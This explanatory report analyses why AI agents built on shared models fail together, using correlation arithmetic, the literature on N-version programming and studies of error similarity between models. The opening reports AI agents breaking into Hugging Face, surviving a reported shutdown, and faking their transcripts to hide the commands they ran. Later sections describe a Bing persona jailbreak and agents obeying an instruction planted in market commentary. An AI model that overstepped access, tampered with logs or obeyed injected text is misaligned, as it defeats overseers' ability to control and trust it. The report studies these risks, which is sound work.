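Logs help only if someone examines them and the agents cannot alter them. The Nightingale Collective said that OpenAI had never told RubyGems its agents were responsible. Willison points out that, if that is right, OpenAI either could not find the incident in its logs or knew and kept quiet. OpenAI's August report gives some support to the first explanation. In it, the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform is from 26 May, two weeks after the flood, but the report's timeline covers only the events around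 the Hugging Face incident.

METR found that about 7% of the agents in its dataset had faked parts of their records, so that the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. All the cases it found were small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

A central operator can also correct many copies at once, which an employer can't do with 1,000 clerks who share a bad habit. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. But the operator has to know where every copy is. OpenAI's staff had reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, but found another version on 29 July. The fix also has to address the right fault. When OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, it closed the known flaw, but the model had been trained while the earlier board existed, and its agents found another route within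 days.

Rare faults also show up sooner with agents. Suppose a fault causes one wrong payment of $4,000 in every 100,000 decisions. If 1,000 clerks at different firms share the fault through a badly written procedure, and each makes 50 decisions a day, they make about 125 wrong payments in a year of 250 working days and lose $500,000. Each firm sees such a payment about once in eight years, so perhaps nobody notices the pattern. If 1,000 agents each make 1,000 decisions a day, the builder could hear of ten wrong payments on the first day. The total loss is $80,000 if the builder corrects the fault after two days, but $1.2 million if it takes 30. After twelve and a half days, the agents have lost as much as the clerks lose in a year.

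The builder can act that quickly only if someone notices the errors, the firms report them, and the losses are small enough to bear while it looks for the cause. A payment to the wrong account may go unnoticed until the supplier complains weeks later. If each error cost $5 million, the firms would lose $50 million on the first day.

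## Why do agents built on the same model fail together?

Agents at 1,000 firms can fail on the same day without ever exchanging a message. They may all depend on one service that breaks, or they may run separately and make the same mistake. If they do exchange messages, one agent's error can also spread to the others. These three kinds of failure have different remedies.

### Three kinds of joint failure

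*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sources of joint loss in roughly this way. The report is about insuring AI agents and has more than 30 authors from insurers, universities and AI companies.

A single point of failure is a component that many agents depend on. If the model provider's service goes down, all 1,000 payments agents stop.

Agents built on the same model can make correlated errors even when they run separately. Suppose a large supplier redesigns its invoices and prints last month's balance above the amount due. Every copy of the model pays the wrong amount, although nothing has broken and each agent reads the invoice on its own. Trout and colleagues use "correlation" more broadly, to cover any outside trigger that raises losses across separate deployments, such as a court ruling that makes many firms liable at once.

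In a cascade, one agent's output or action harms the next. For example, one firm's agent accepts false bank details for a supplier and forwards them to its partners' agents, which update their own records and forward them again. Trout and colleagues call this systemic risk because it comes from interaction between agents.

One can tell the three causes apart by asking what would have prevented the failure. Cutting all contact between the agents would stop the false bank details from spreading, but every copy would still misread the new invoice. If each firm ran its own copy of the model on its own machines, the provider's outage would not affect them, but the copies would still misread the invoice. Only a different model or a check outside the model might get the amount right.

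Real incidents can combine all three. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face shared a model, a package store and a message board.

### What the firms share

| Shared dependency | How firms fail together | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Every copy makes the same mistake on the same input | Correlated errors |
| Provider's service and updates | An outage or bad update reaches every product on the model | Single point of failure |
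| Training data | Different models learn the same error or hidden flaw | Correlated errors |
| Builder's code and tools | One bug or unsafe setting reaches every customer | Single point of failure |
| Protocols for connecting agents to tools | Separate systems have the same weakness | Correlated errors |
| Cloud hosts | An outage stops agents that run on different models | Single point of failure |
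| News and data that agents read | One false item misleads many agents | Correlated errors, or a cascade if agents also write the data |

A model provider appears twice in this table because it both runs a service and supplies the weights. Trout and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 change to GPT-4o as an example of a bad update. It made the model flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it a week later. Retiring a model has a similar effect, since thousands of firms must move to a new one whose errors they do not yet know.

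Agents can also share a cloud host or a builder. Trout and colleagues estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking on which agents run. In the payments example, all 1,000 firms run the same builder's code, whichever model it calls.

Nearly all models may share some weaknesses, such as poisoned training data or vulnerability to the same jailbreak. According to Trout and colleagues, researchers had demonstrated such attacks by mid-2026, but none had caused a major loss.

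Agents on unrelated models can also fail together if they read the same thing. A false report that a bank has collapsed could lead agents on three different models to withhold all payments to it. If agents also write material that other agents read, they can reinforce the error. Trout and colleagues describe an apparent case from early 2023, when users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then read those posts in later conversations, and the persona became easier to bring out.

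A firm may not know which of these dependencies it shares with others. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that knowledge of risks often stays with one company in the supply chain, probably because of commercial confidentiality. A firm that buys agents from two builders to spread its risk could find out during an outage that both run on the same model.

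Trout and colleagues also give two reasons why joint failures may be less common than the table suggests. Each provider offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, so two firms with the same provider do not necessarily share weights. Most builders also keep a backup from another provider. The builder's software can switch to the backup in an outage because it can detect that the model has stopped answering, but nothing triggers the switch when the model gives a wrong answer.

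### How concentrated is the market?

Trout and colleagues write that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They cite two sources for this, but neither counts deployments.

In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a market report from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimate that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together. In November 2025 they asked 495 decision-makers at US companies what share of their AI workloads ran on each model, then weighted the answers by the size of each company's use. The estimate covers only spending in the United States, and Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. By the report's own definition, only 16% of the systems in large companies and 27% of those in start-ups were true agents, so the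 estimate mostly reflects spending on other software.

The other source, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), does look at agents. It examined 30 prominent products as of December 2025 and found that nearly all of them relied on models from the same three providers. But the index doesn't weight products by their number of users, and it leaves out agents built for a single field, so it would exclude the payments agent.

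Other counts also show high concentration but differ on which company leads. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put the three companies' combined share at 77%, with Anthropic ahead at 32%. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring applications built on language models, put their combined share among its own customers at about 76% in September 2025, with OpenAI at 55% and Anthropic at 7%.

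Three companies appear to have supplied most of the models behind business software in late 2025. The figures are much less useful for estimating how many agents a fault at any one company would affect.

### How correlation changes the numbers

Suppose N firms each have a probability p of failing in a given month, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two firms. At ρ = 0, one firm's failure says nothing about another's. At ρ = 1, either all the firms fail or none do. Then:

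- variance of the number of failures = N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)
- effective number of independent systems = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The variance measures how widely the number of failures varies from month to month, and its square root is the standard deviation. If N firms fail independently, each with probability p in a given month, the variance is N × p × (1 − p). Correlation adds a small amount to the variance for every pair of firms, and these amounts add up because 1,000 firms form almost half a million pairs. The effective number of firms is the number of independent firms that would have an equally steady failure rate.

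Take 1,000 firms that each have a 1% chance of failure per month. The average is 10 failures a month whatever the correlation.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation | Effective number of independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 2 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect between any two firms, reduces the effective number of independent firms from 1,000 to 91. Adding more firms does not help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two at ρ = 0.5, even with a million firms.

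Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, reach the same conclusion with a more elaborate model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They treat a shared AI model as a risk that stays the same however many agents run on it. They conclude that monitoring can't remove this risk, so regulators would have to limit dependence on any one model in advance. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are only illustrative. Its conclusion also depends on the assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action. If a bank held large transfers for a day, some of the harm would become reversible, and monitoring could then reduce it.

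A correlation of 0.5 could arise if half of each firm's 1% risk came from its own faults and half from a single fault in the shared model that stops every firm. The average would still be 10 failures a month, but in 199 months out of 200 only about five firms would fail, half as many as if all the faults were separate. In the remaining month, which would come about once in 17 years, all 1,000 would fail.

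Suppose the builder spreads the firms evenly over three providers. Each provider independently has the same 1-in-200 chance of a shared fault each month.

| | All faults separate | One provider | Three providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures a month | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 70 | 41 |
| Effective number of independent systems | 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| At least 300 firms fail | practically never | one month in 200 | one month in 67 |
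| All 1,000 firms fail | practically never | one month in 200 | one month in 8 million |

With three providers, large failures happen three times as often, but each is a third of the size, and total failure almost never happens. Firms lose much of this benefit if too many of them choose the same provider. If 800 do so and the others split between the other two, the effective number falls from six to three.

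The figure of one month in 8 million assumes that the three providers fail independently. If all three run on a cloud host that fails once in 1,000 months, all the firms stop about once in 1,000 months, which is 8,000 times as often. A fault in the builder's own code could also stop them all at once. Such calculations are therefore reliable only if they include the shared dependencies, and one omission can affect the result more than all the dependencies listed.

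The correlation also does not show how bad the worst month would be. Suppose that about 100 of the 1,000 firms fail in one month in ten, and none fail in the other nine. The average is 10 failures a month and ρ is about 0.1. If all 1,000 firms fail in one month in 1,000 and about nine fail in each of the others, the average and the correlation are nearly the same. A builder that could compensate 200 firms in a month would survive the first pattern indefinitely, but the second would eventually bankrupt it.

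### Independent authors, shared mistakes

Using different models should help only to the extent that their errors differ. Software engineers studied a similar problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the system uses the majority's answer. With three versions, two correct ones outvote a faulty one, provided the versions fail independently.

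*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and each version ran on a million test inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the 1986 paper as rejecting independence at the 99% confidence level.

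Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose no program fails on the easiest 99% of inputs, and each program fails on a tenth of the remaining 1%. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, and two programs both fail on a tenth of a tenth of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent, even though the correlation between their failures is only about 0.1.

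Two models from different providers might both read a clean, typed invoice correctly but misread a smudged one that lists two currencies. Researchers have measured how similar different models' errors are.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. Extra versions can still help. In the example above, a failure of both programs is ten times rarer than a failure of one. But it is wrong to multiply the two error rates and claim one failure in a million.

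A firm also cannot easily test a claim that two models fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. A payments firm would have the same difficulty even if it could tolerate a higher failure rate. By the 3/N rule, it would need about three million invoices without a joint failure to show that two models fail together less than once in a million.

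Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that interest has revived because language models can now write extra versions cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to consider them independent than there was for versions written by 27 programmers. According to Brilliant and colleagues, minor differences in how the programmers worked would probably not have reduced the shared failures much. By analogy, giving two copies of a model slightly different instructions probably won't make them much more independent.

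### Cascades between agents

So far the agents have not affected one another. In a cascade, one agent's error causes errors in others, and the size of the failure depends on how many further errors each one causes. Suppose every agent that accepts false bank details forwards them to agents at 20 other firms, each of which has a 4% chance of accepting them. Each error then causes 0.8 further errors on average, and the expected total, including the first, is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five firms. At 4.8%, each error causes 0.96 more and the expected total is 25 firms. Above 5%, each error causes more than one other on average, and the chain can grow until it runs out of agents to reach. Even then, chains often die out by chance. At 6%, about two in three stop by themselves, so a firm that has seen two or three stop could easily conclude that the problem is harmless.

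Nagaraj and Lee find a threshold of the same kind. In their model, firms can limit contagion by separating groups of agents and by using agents different enough that one attack does not work on all of them. These measures leave the risk from the shared model itself in place.

A shared model makes cascades worse, even at the same average acceptance rate, because the agents accept the same false messages. Suppose again that agents accept 4% of false messages. If the agents differ and judge each message independently, a typical chain reaches about five firms. If they are identical copies, perhaps 4% of false messages fool every copy and the rest fool none. Then, if the first agent accepts a false message, every other agent that receives it will accept it too.

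Agents may also reinforce each other's errors when one is supposed to check another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this conformity bias and lists it separately from cascades and from the shared weaknesses of similar models. Trout and colleagues give an example from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers tested six agents. Two agents received the same scam and correctly judged it to be fake, but they agreed with each other instead of checking further, and became too confident that their system was safe. If one of them had been wrong, the other's agreement would have been of little use as a check.

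Backups can also cause cascading failures. If three providers each serve a third of the market and one goes down, its customers' software switches to the other two, and each must suddenly handle 50% more traffic. If either lacks the spare capacity, the outage spreads to firms that never used the first provider.

Within one firm, managers can stop a cascade by switching off the connections between agents, but this is much harder between firms. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents in different organisations can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. In the bank-details example, a firm that spots the error can correct its own records but not those of the companies its agent has already misinformed.

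### Why firms choose the same model anyway

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) explains why firms may not seek variety even if it protects the group. In its model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluators or with an algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked applicant still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluators, but if both firms use it, they share its mistakes.

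A simplified version shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two firms are choosing from one excellent applicant and many poor ones. Each firm's own evaluators rank her first half the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put her first puts her too low for either firm to reach.

| | Firm A's chance of hiring her | Firm B's chance | Chance that either does |
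|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Firm A switches to the algorithm | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Firm A gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever firm B does. Firm B then gains by switching too, from 32.5% to 35%. Each choice is sensible, but both firms end up worse off than when they started, even though nothing malfunctions and the algorithm is better than the evaluators throughout. This happens because running the same algorithm a second time catches nothing that the first run missed.

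This outcome requires the algorithm's advantage to be fairly small. If the algorithm found the applicant 80% of the time, each firm would have a 40% chance when both used it, and the switch would benefit everyone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit to how much a hiring market can lose when firms follow their own interests. It also finds that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its model, but leaves open whether this holds in other models of monoculture. Such results are reassuring about the average quality of decisions, but they do not cover the rare month in which every firm fails at once.

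Payments agents seldom compete for a single prize, so the hiring model does not directly apply, but they do share other things, such as the builder's support staff. Suppose the staff can repair 20 firms a day. If ten firms fail, all are working again by evening, but if 1,000 fail together, the last waits 50 days. A firm that joins the shared model makes this queue longer for the other 999, but has no reason to consider their wait when choosing a model.

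### What sharing is good for

A shared model may still be the better choice because it is often more reliable. Suppose each of the 1,000 firms switched to a different, less thoroughly tested model, and each firm's chance of failure rose from 1% to 3% a month. Over 200 months, they could expect 6,000 failures, compared with 2,000 if they kept the shared model, even counting the month in which everyone fails. Most firms would reasonably prefer the shared model, but a supplier that could not survive a month in which none of its customers paid might prefer the 6,000 separate failures.

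A shared model also needs less testing. By the 3/N rule, a test that takes 30,000 invoices for one model would take 30 million for 1,000 different ones. A mix of models may also be easier to break into if an attacker needs only one weak agent to reach a supplier that deals with all the firms.

A provider can also fix a fault in a shared model for everyone at once, whereas with 1,000 different models each firm would have to discover for itself that its agent misreads the new invoice. Trout and colleagues think people underrate this advantage. Because companies rebuild much of the technology every few months, hidden faults have less time to build up than in a product used for decades.

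Every such correction is an update that reaches all the firms, so a bad one can do as much damage as the fault it was meant to fix. A builder can limit this by sending an update to ten firms first and waiting a few days before releasing it to the other 990. If the new version pays invoices twice, ten firms lose money instead of 1,000. The delay does not protect against an error that appears only at the end of the financial year, because by then all the firms will be running the new version.

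## How similar are the errors of different models, and does using several providers help?

A firm that worries about depending on one provider can move some of its agents to another company's model or have a second model check the first. Whether this prevents wrong payments depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured this mostly with exam questions, and they disagree about how to interpret the results.

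### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They excluded all other questions because two good models agree most of the time just by both being right. Their data came from two public leaderboards, which record many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions.

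| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options and the HELM questions have four. Some pairs of models shared errors far more often than the average. When both were wrong, a Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Buying both would have given a firm almost no variety.

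On both HELM and Hugging Face, models agreed more if they came from the same company or were more accurate. On HELM, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 14. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture about 8, while the same difference in accuracy added 5. Accuracy therefore seems to matter more than the provider on HELM, but not on Hugging Face.

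Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Their measure extends an older one:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the older version of the measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues refined this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gave to every option.

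The researchers then had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model). Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they explain partly by judges accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A firm that uses a second model to approve the first one's payments has the same problem.

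Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job to see what such agreement could do outside an exam. Each firm used a language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the 20th power). If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none. When the firms used different models, about 20% got none. Using different models helped a lot, but still left over 60 times as many applicants without an interview as independent rankings would.

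But some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and 20 careful human recruiters would have rejected them too, so independence may be the wrong standard.

### How similar would independent models be?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) generalize this doubt in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that nobody can call models too similar without first deciding how similar independent models would be, and that this decision depends on what one chooses to treat as normal. The objection comes from within the field, since Garg also worked on the leaderboard study and Raghavan co-wrote the hiring model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

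Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Both get the 60 easy ones right. On the 40 hard ones, each is right half the time, independently of the other, so each scores 80.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| What two independent models scoring 80 would get if all questions were equally hard | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| What these two models get | 70 | 10 | 20 |

An analyst who looks only at the scores will conclude that the models share mistakes, because both fail on 10 questions instead of 4, but differences in question difficulty explain all of the extra shared failures. Tempting wrong answers also make models look more alike in the figures from HELM. If one wrong option attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two unconnected models that are both wrong will give the same answer about 54% of the time, compared with 33% if the three options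 were equally tempting.

When Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline and reanalysed both leaderboards, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Some remained in the Hugging Face data, where the models fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to which subjects they were good at.

But researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard if most models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, those models seemed independent, because each shared mistake made the question look hard. The similarity appeared once they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues therefore say they can't tell whether the HELM result means that the models are independent or that they are all so alike that the method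 can't detect the similarity.

For a firm that wants a second model as a check, how often both models err together matters more than why. In the example, the second model fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and that rate determines how useful it is as a check. The cause matters when the firm tries to reduce these shared errors. Models with different training may not share a learned mistake, but switching models does not help when an invoice is too smudged to read.

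The choice of baseline matters even more for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how likely 568 events were, after the outcomes were known. He defined the error as the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, and he concludes that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise".

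The models may have seen some of the outcomes in their training data. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Without these questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. Excluding them removes the most obvious leaks, but questions whose outcomes only one or two of the models had seen would remain.

The bigger difficulty is that both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two models each choose between 30% and 70% by a separate coin toss, whatever the question, and half the events happen. The correlation between their errors is then 0.86, higher than any that Spiro found. He compares his figures with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this is fair only if the earlier research calculated errors in the same way. His better evidence for a shared fault is that all three models overestimated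 the likelihood of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Competing companies can train their models on much the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove results about how often several models fail on the same case when they all learn from one dataset. Training more models on the same data helps if the errors come from chance during training, because at least one model will probably get the case right, but the models may all fail if the data contain no example of the case.

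Suppose one invoice in 10,000 has an unusual layout, and a provider trains its model on a sample of 10,000 invoices. The chance that the sample contains none with this layout is 37%. If three providers use the same sample, the chance that all three models lack an example is still 37%. If each provider collects its own sample, the chance falls to 5% (0.37 cubed). It would also be 5% for one provider with a sample of 30,000. In this respect, extra providers help only by adding data, and outsiders seldom know how much training data the leading companies have in common.

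Later stages of training can also make models more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave four small models from different developers a set of questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. By the formula for the effective number of independent systems, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and ten agents on ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2. Splitting the ten agents evenly between two models would raise the number only from 1.4 to about 1.8, assuming the same average correlations.

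Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference training, in which a developer trains a model to give the kind of answer that people or other models rated higher. They compared versions of one model family from before and after this training. The correlation among copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished products, which differ in many ways at once. Telling copies to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a specialist, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. That is a larger reduction than experience with N-version programming would suggest, so varied instructions may be worth trying. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that questions about misconceptions may exaggerate how alike the models are.

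Developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, studied how this affects shared security weaknesses. They estimated how many different attacks it takes to defeat every model in a group. For eight models from five developers, the average was 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained all eight on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after more training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of ten small models, robustness fell by 15% for the group but only 5% for the individual models, so a buyer who tested each model separately would have missed most of the change.

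Company names are therefore a poor guide to how differently models behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families may overstate the diversity of a set of models, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

### Trading agents that read the same commentary

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) go further in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, claiming that adding providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure. Their evidence comes from simulated financial markets in which the agents' actions move the price.

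The researchers first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, how much the price fluctuated, and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that the gap explained, since trading on the gap pushes the price towards the true value. They then compared the remaining trades for each of the 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models were, the more similar their remaining trades. Whether the two came from the same provider made no significant difference.

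The shared part of this behaviour does not average out, however many models trade. Ross and colleagues call it a risk floor and estimate its variance at 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. Even an unlimited number of such models would therefore reduce variance only about as much as two independent ones.

In the next experiment, Ross and colleagues had copies of one model trade a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the agents received a rough estimate of it. For all three models tested, the tracking error, which is the average distance between price and true value, fell steadily as model agents replaced random traders. It was between 1.3 and 2.1 when only model agents were trading. The agents' similarity did no harm here because they all traded towards roughly the right value.

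The researchers then added market commentary, which every agent read in every round. Mixed, neutral comments did little damage. But when eight comments all claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high, the tracking error rose with the share of model agents, reaching five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three had always done so with neutral comments.

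These results demonstrate well how agreement can turn from a benefit into a danger, but they are much weaker evidence against using several providers.

The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can shift six results. The significance tests treat the pairs as separate observations, which makes the link with capability less certain than it looks. The finding about providers is even weaker. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. That is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

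Most of the listed models are also small, cheap versions, and some are well behind the best models of 2026. GPT-5.4 nano ranks third of the eight on one of the two capability measures and seventh on the other, so it is unclear what "more capable" means for such models.

The baseline is a problem here too. Ross and colleagues removed only the response to the price gap, so what remained included responses to trends and analysts' opinions. Two models may react alike because both are using that information sensibly. The researchers acknowledge this, but their measure does not separate sensible agreement from shared mistakes.

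The market experiments included five runs of each condition without the added commentary and three with it. No market contained models from different providers, so the experiments could not show what mixing providers does. According to an argument in the paper's appendix, mixing would remove the error specific to one model family but not the error caused by shared circumstances. This argument is more favourable to using a second provider than the paper's main conclusion is.

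The false commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value. Agents that obeyed would push the price roughly 20 to 23% below the true value, so a large tracking error mainly shows that they followed bad advice in their input. This is still a useful warning for a payments firm, because models from both Anthropic and Google followed the commentary. A forged notice about a supplier's new bank account might likewise fool agents that use either provider's models.

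### From answers to actions

The leaderboard studies do not cover agents at work. An exam question has only a few wrong answers, so two models that both get it wrong will often give the same answer. An agent can go wrong in many more ways, which should make identical failures rarer. But some costly decisions have only two options, such as whether to pay or hold an invoice, and two models that both decide wrongly will then make the same mistake.

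The evidence on agents is mixed. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software tools. On 58% of the tasks, different models used similar tools when they succeeded. But a single model's choice of tools varied from one attempt to the next, and the paper attributes many failures to this randomness rather than to a lack of ability. Such failures would usually happen at different times at different firms, even if they all used the same model.

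*ProbeAgent* (2026) analysed 1,244 failures by agents and identified specific errors that persisted when the researchers changed the model version or the surrounding software. That comparison started from only four tasks, but it suggests that a firm should not rely on an older version of the same model as its backup.

Models from different providers may also share important errors even when their outputs differ in less important ways. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared product recommendations from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and found that the models recommended different brands but tended to leave out the same ones. Similarly, two payments agents might write very different emails to a supplier but miss the same sign of fraud.

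The environment agents act in can make their choices less alike. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market and found extreme agreement among agents on the first day. Prices, capacities and ratings then changed in response to the agents' choices, and whether the agreement lasted depended on these market arrangements, not on the models. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models kept making similar choices even when rewarded for differing, whereas people learned to vary their choices. An agent has to choose another carrier when its first choice has no free lorries, but a fraudster's bank account has no such limit and can accept every payment.

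The exam results are therefore good evidence that different models share many weaknesses, but a weak basis for estimating how often agents built on those models would make the same wrong payment. They may also be out of date. The newest models in the hiring simulation date from 2024, and if errors become more alike as models improve, today's models share more of them than those did.

### What a second provider is worth

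| Fault | Does a second provider help? |
|---|---|
| Outage, or a provider retires a model | Yes, if the software can switch and the second provider has room |
| Bad update | Yes, once someone notices, unless both providers make the same mistake |
| Mistake learned by one model | Partly, because models' mistakes overlap |
| Gap or error in common training data | Little |
| False or confusing document that both models read | Little, unless one of them happens to resist it |
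| Fault in the builder's code or a shared cloud host | No |

How much a firm gains also depends on how it uses the second model. Dividing 1,000 firms among three providers makes it much less likely that all the firms fail together, but each firm still has only one model reading its invoices. To catch that model's mistakes, a firm can have a second model read every invoice separately and hold the payment if the two readings differ.

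The firm that handles 10,000 invoices a year loses $200,000 if its model gets 50 of them wrong at $4,000 each. Suppose the second model also gets 50 wrong, 20 of them on the same invoices, and that both models give the same wrong amount on 12 of those 20. Those 12 payments go through because the models agree, and they cost the firm $48,000. The models disagree on 68 invoices: 30 that only the first gets wrong, 30 that only the second gets wrong, and 8 that they get wrong in different ways. If a clerk checks all 68 and resolves them correctly, the firm saves $152,000.

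If the errors were independent and matched by chance a third of the time, only one wrong payment would get through in 12 years. A firm that relied on this calculation would underestimate its remaining losses more than 100-fold, but it would still be right to use the second model.

The share of matching answers in this example (12 out of 20) is the HELM average, and the overlap of 20 invoices is an assumption. A firm can estimate both from its own records. Fifty errors are enough to estimate roughly how often the second model fails on the same invoice, but they show little about a rare error that costs millions.

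Using a variety of models can also reduce accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate. A firm would be unwise to switch to a less accurate model just to be different. A less accurate model does less harm as a checker, because most of its extra mistakes only send more invoices to the clerk.

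Neither use of a second model gives much protection against a convincing forgery. If both models treat a forged notice about a supplier's new bank account as genuine, the payment will go through. The firm needs a check that does not depend on the notice, such as calling the supplier on the telephone number it already had.

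## Have shared failures happened, and could insurers carry a large one?

Ordinary software has already had a shared failure that cost billions. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many by hand. Trout and colleagues put the losses in the United States at tens of billions of dollars.

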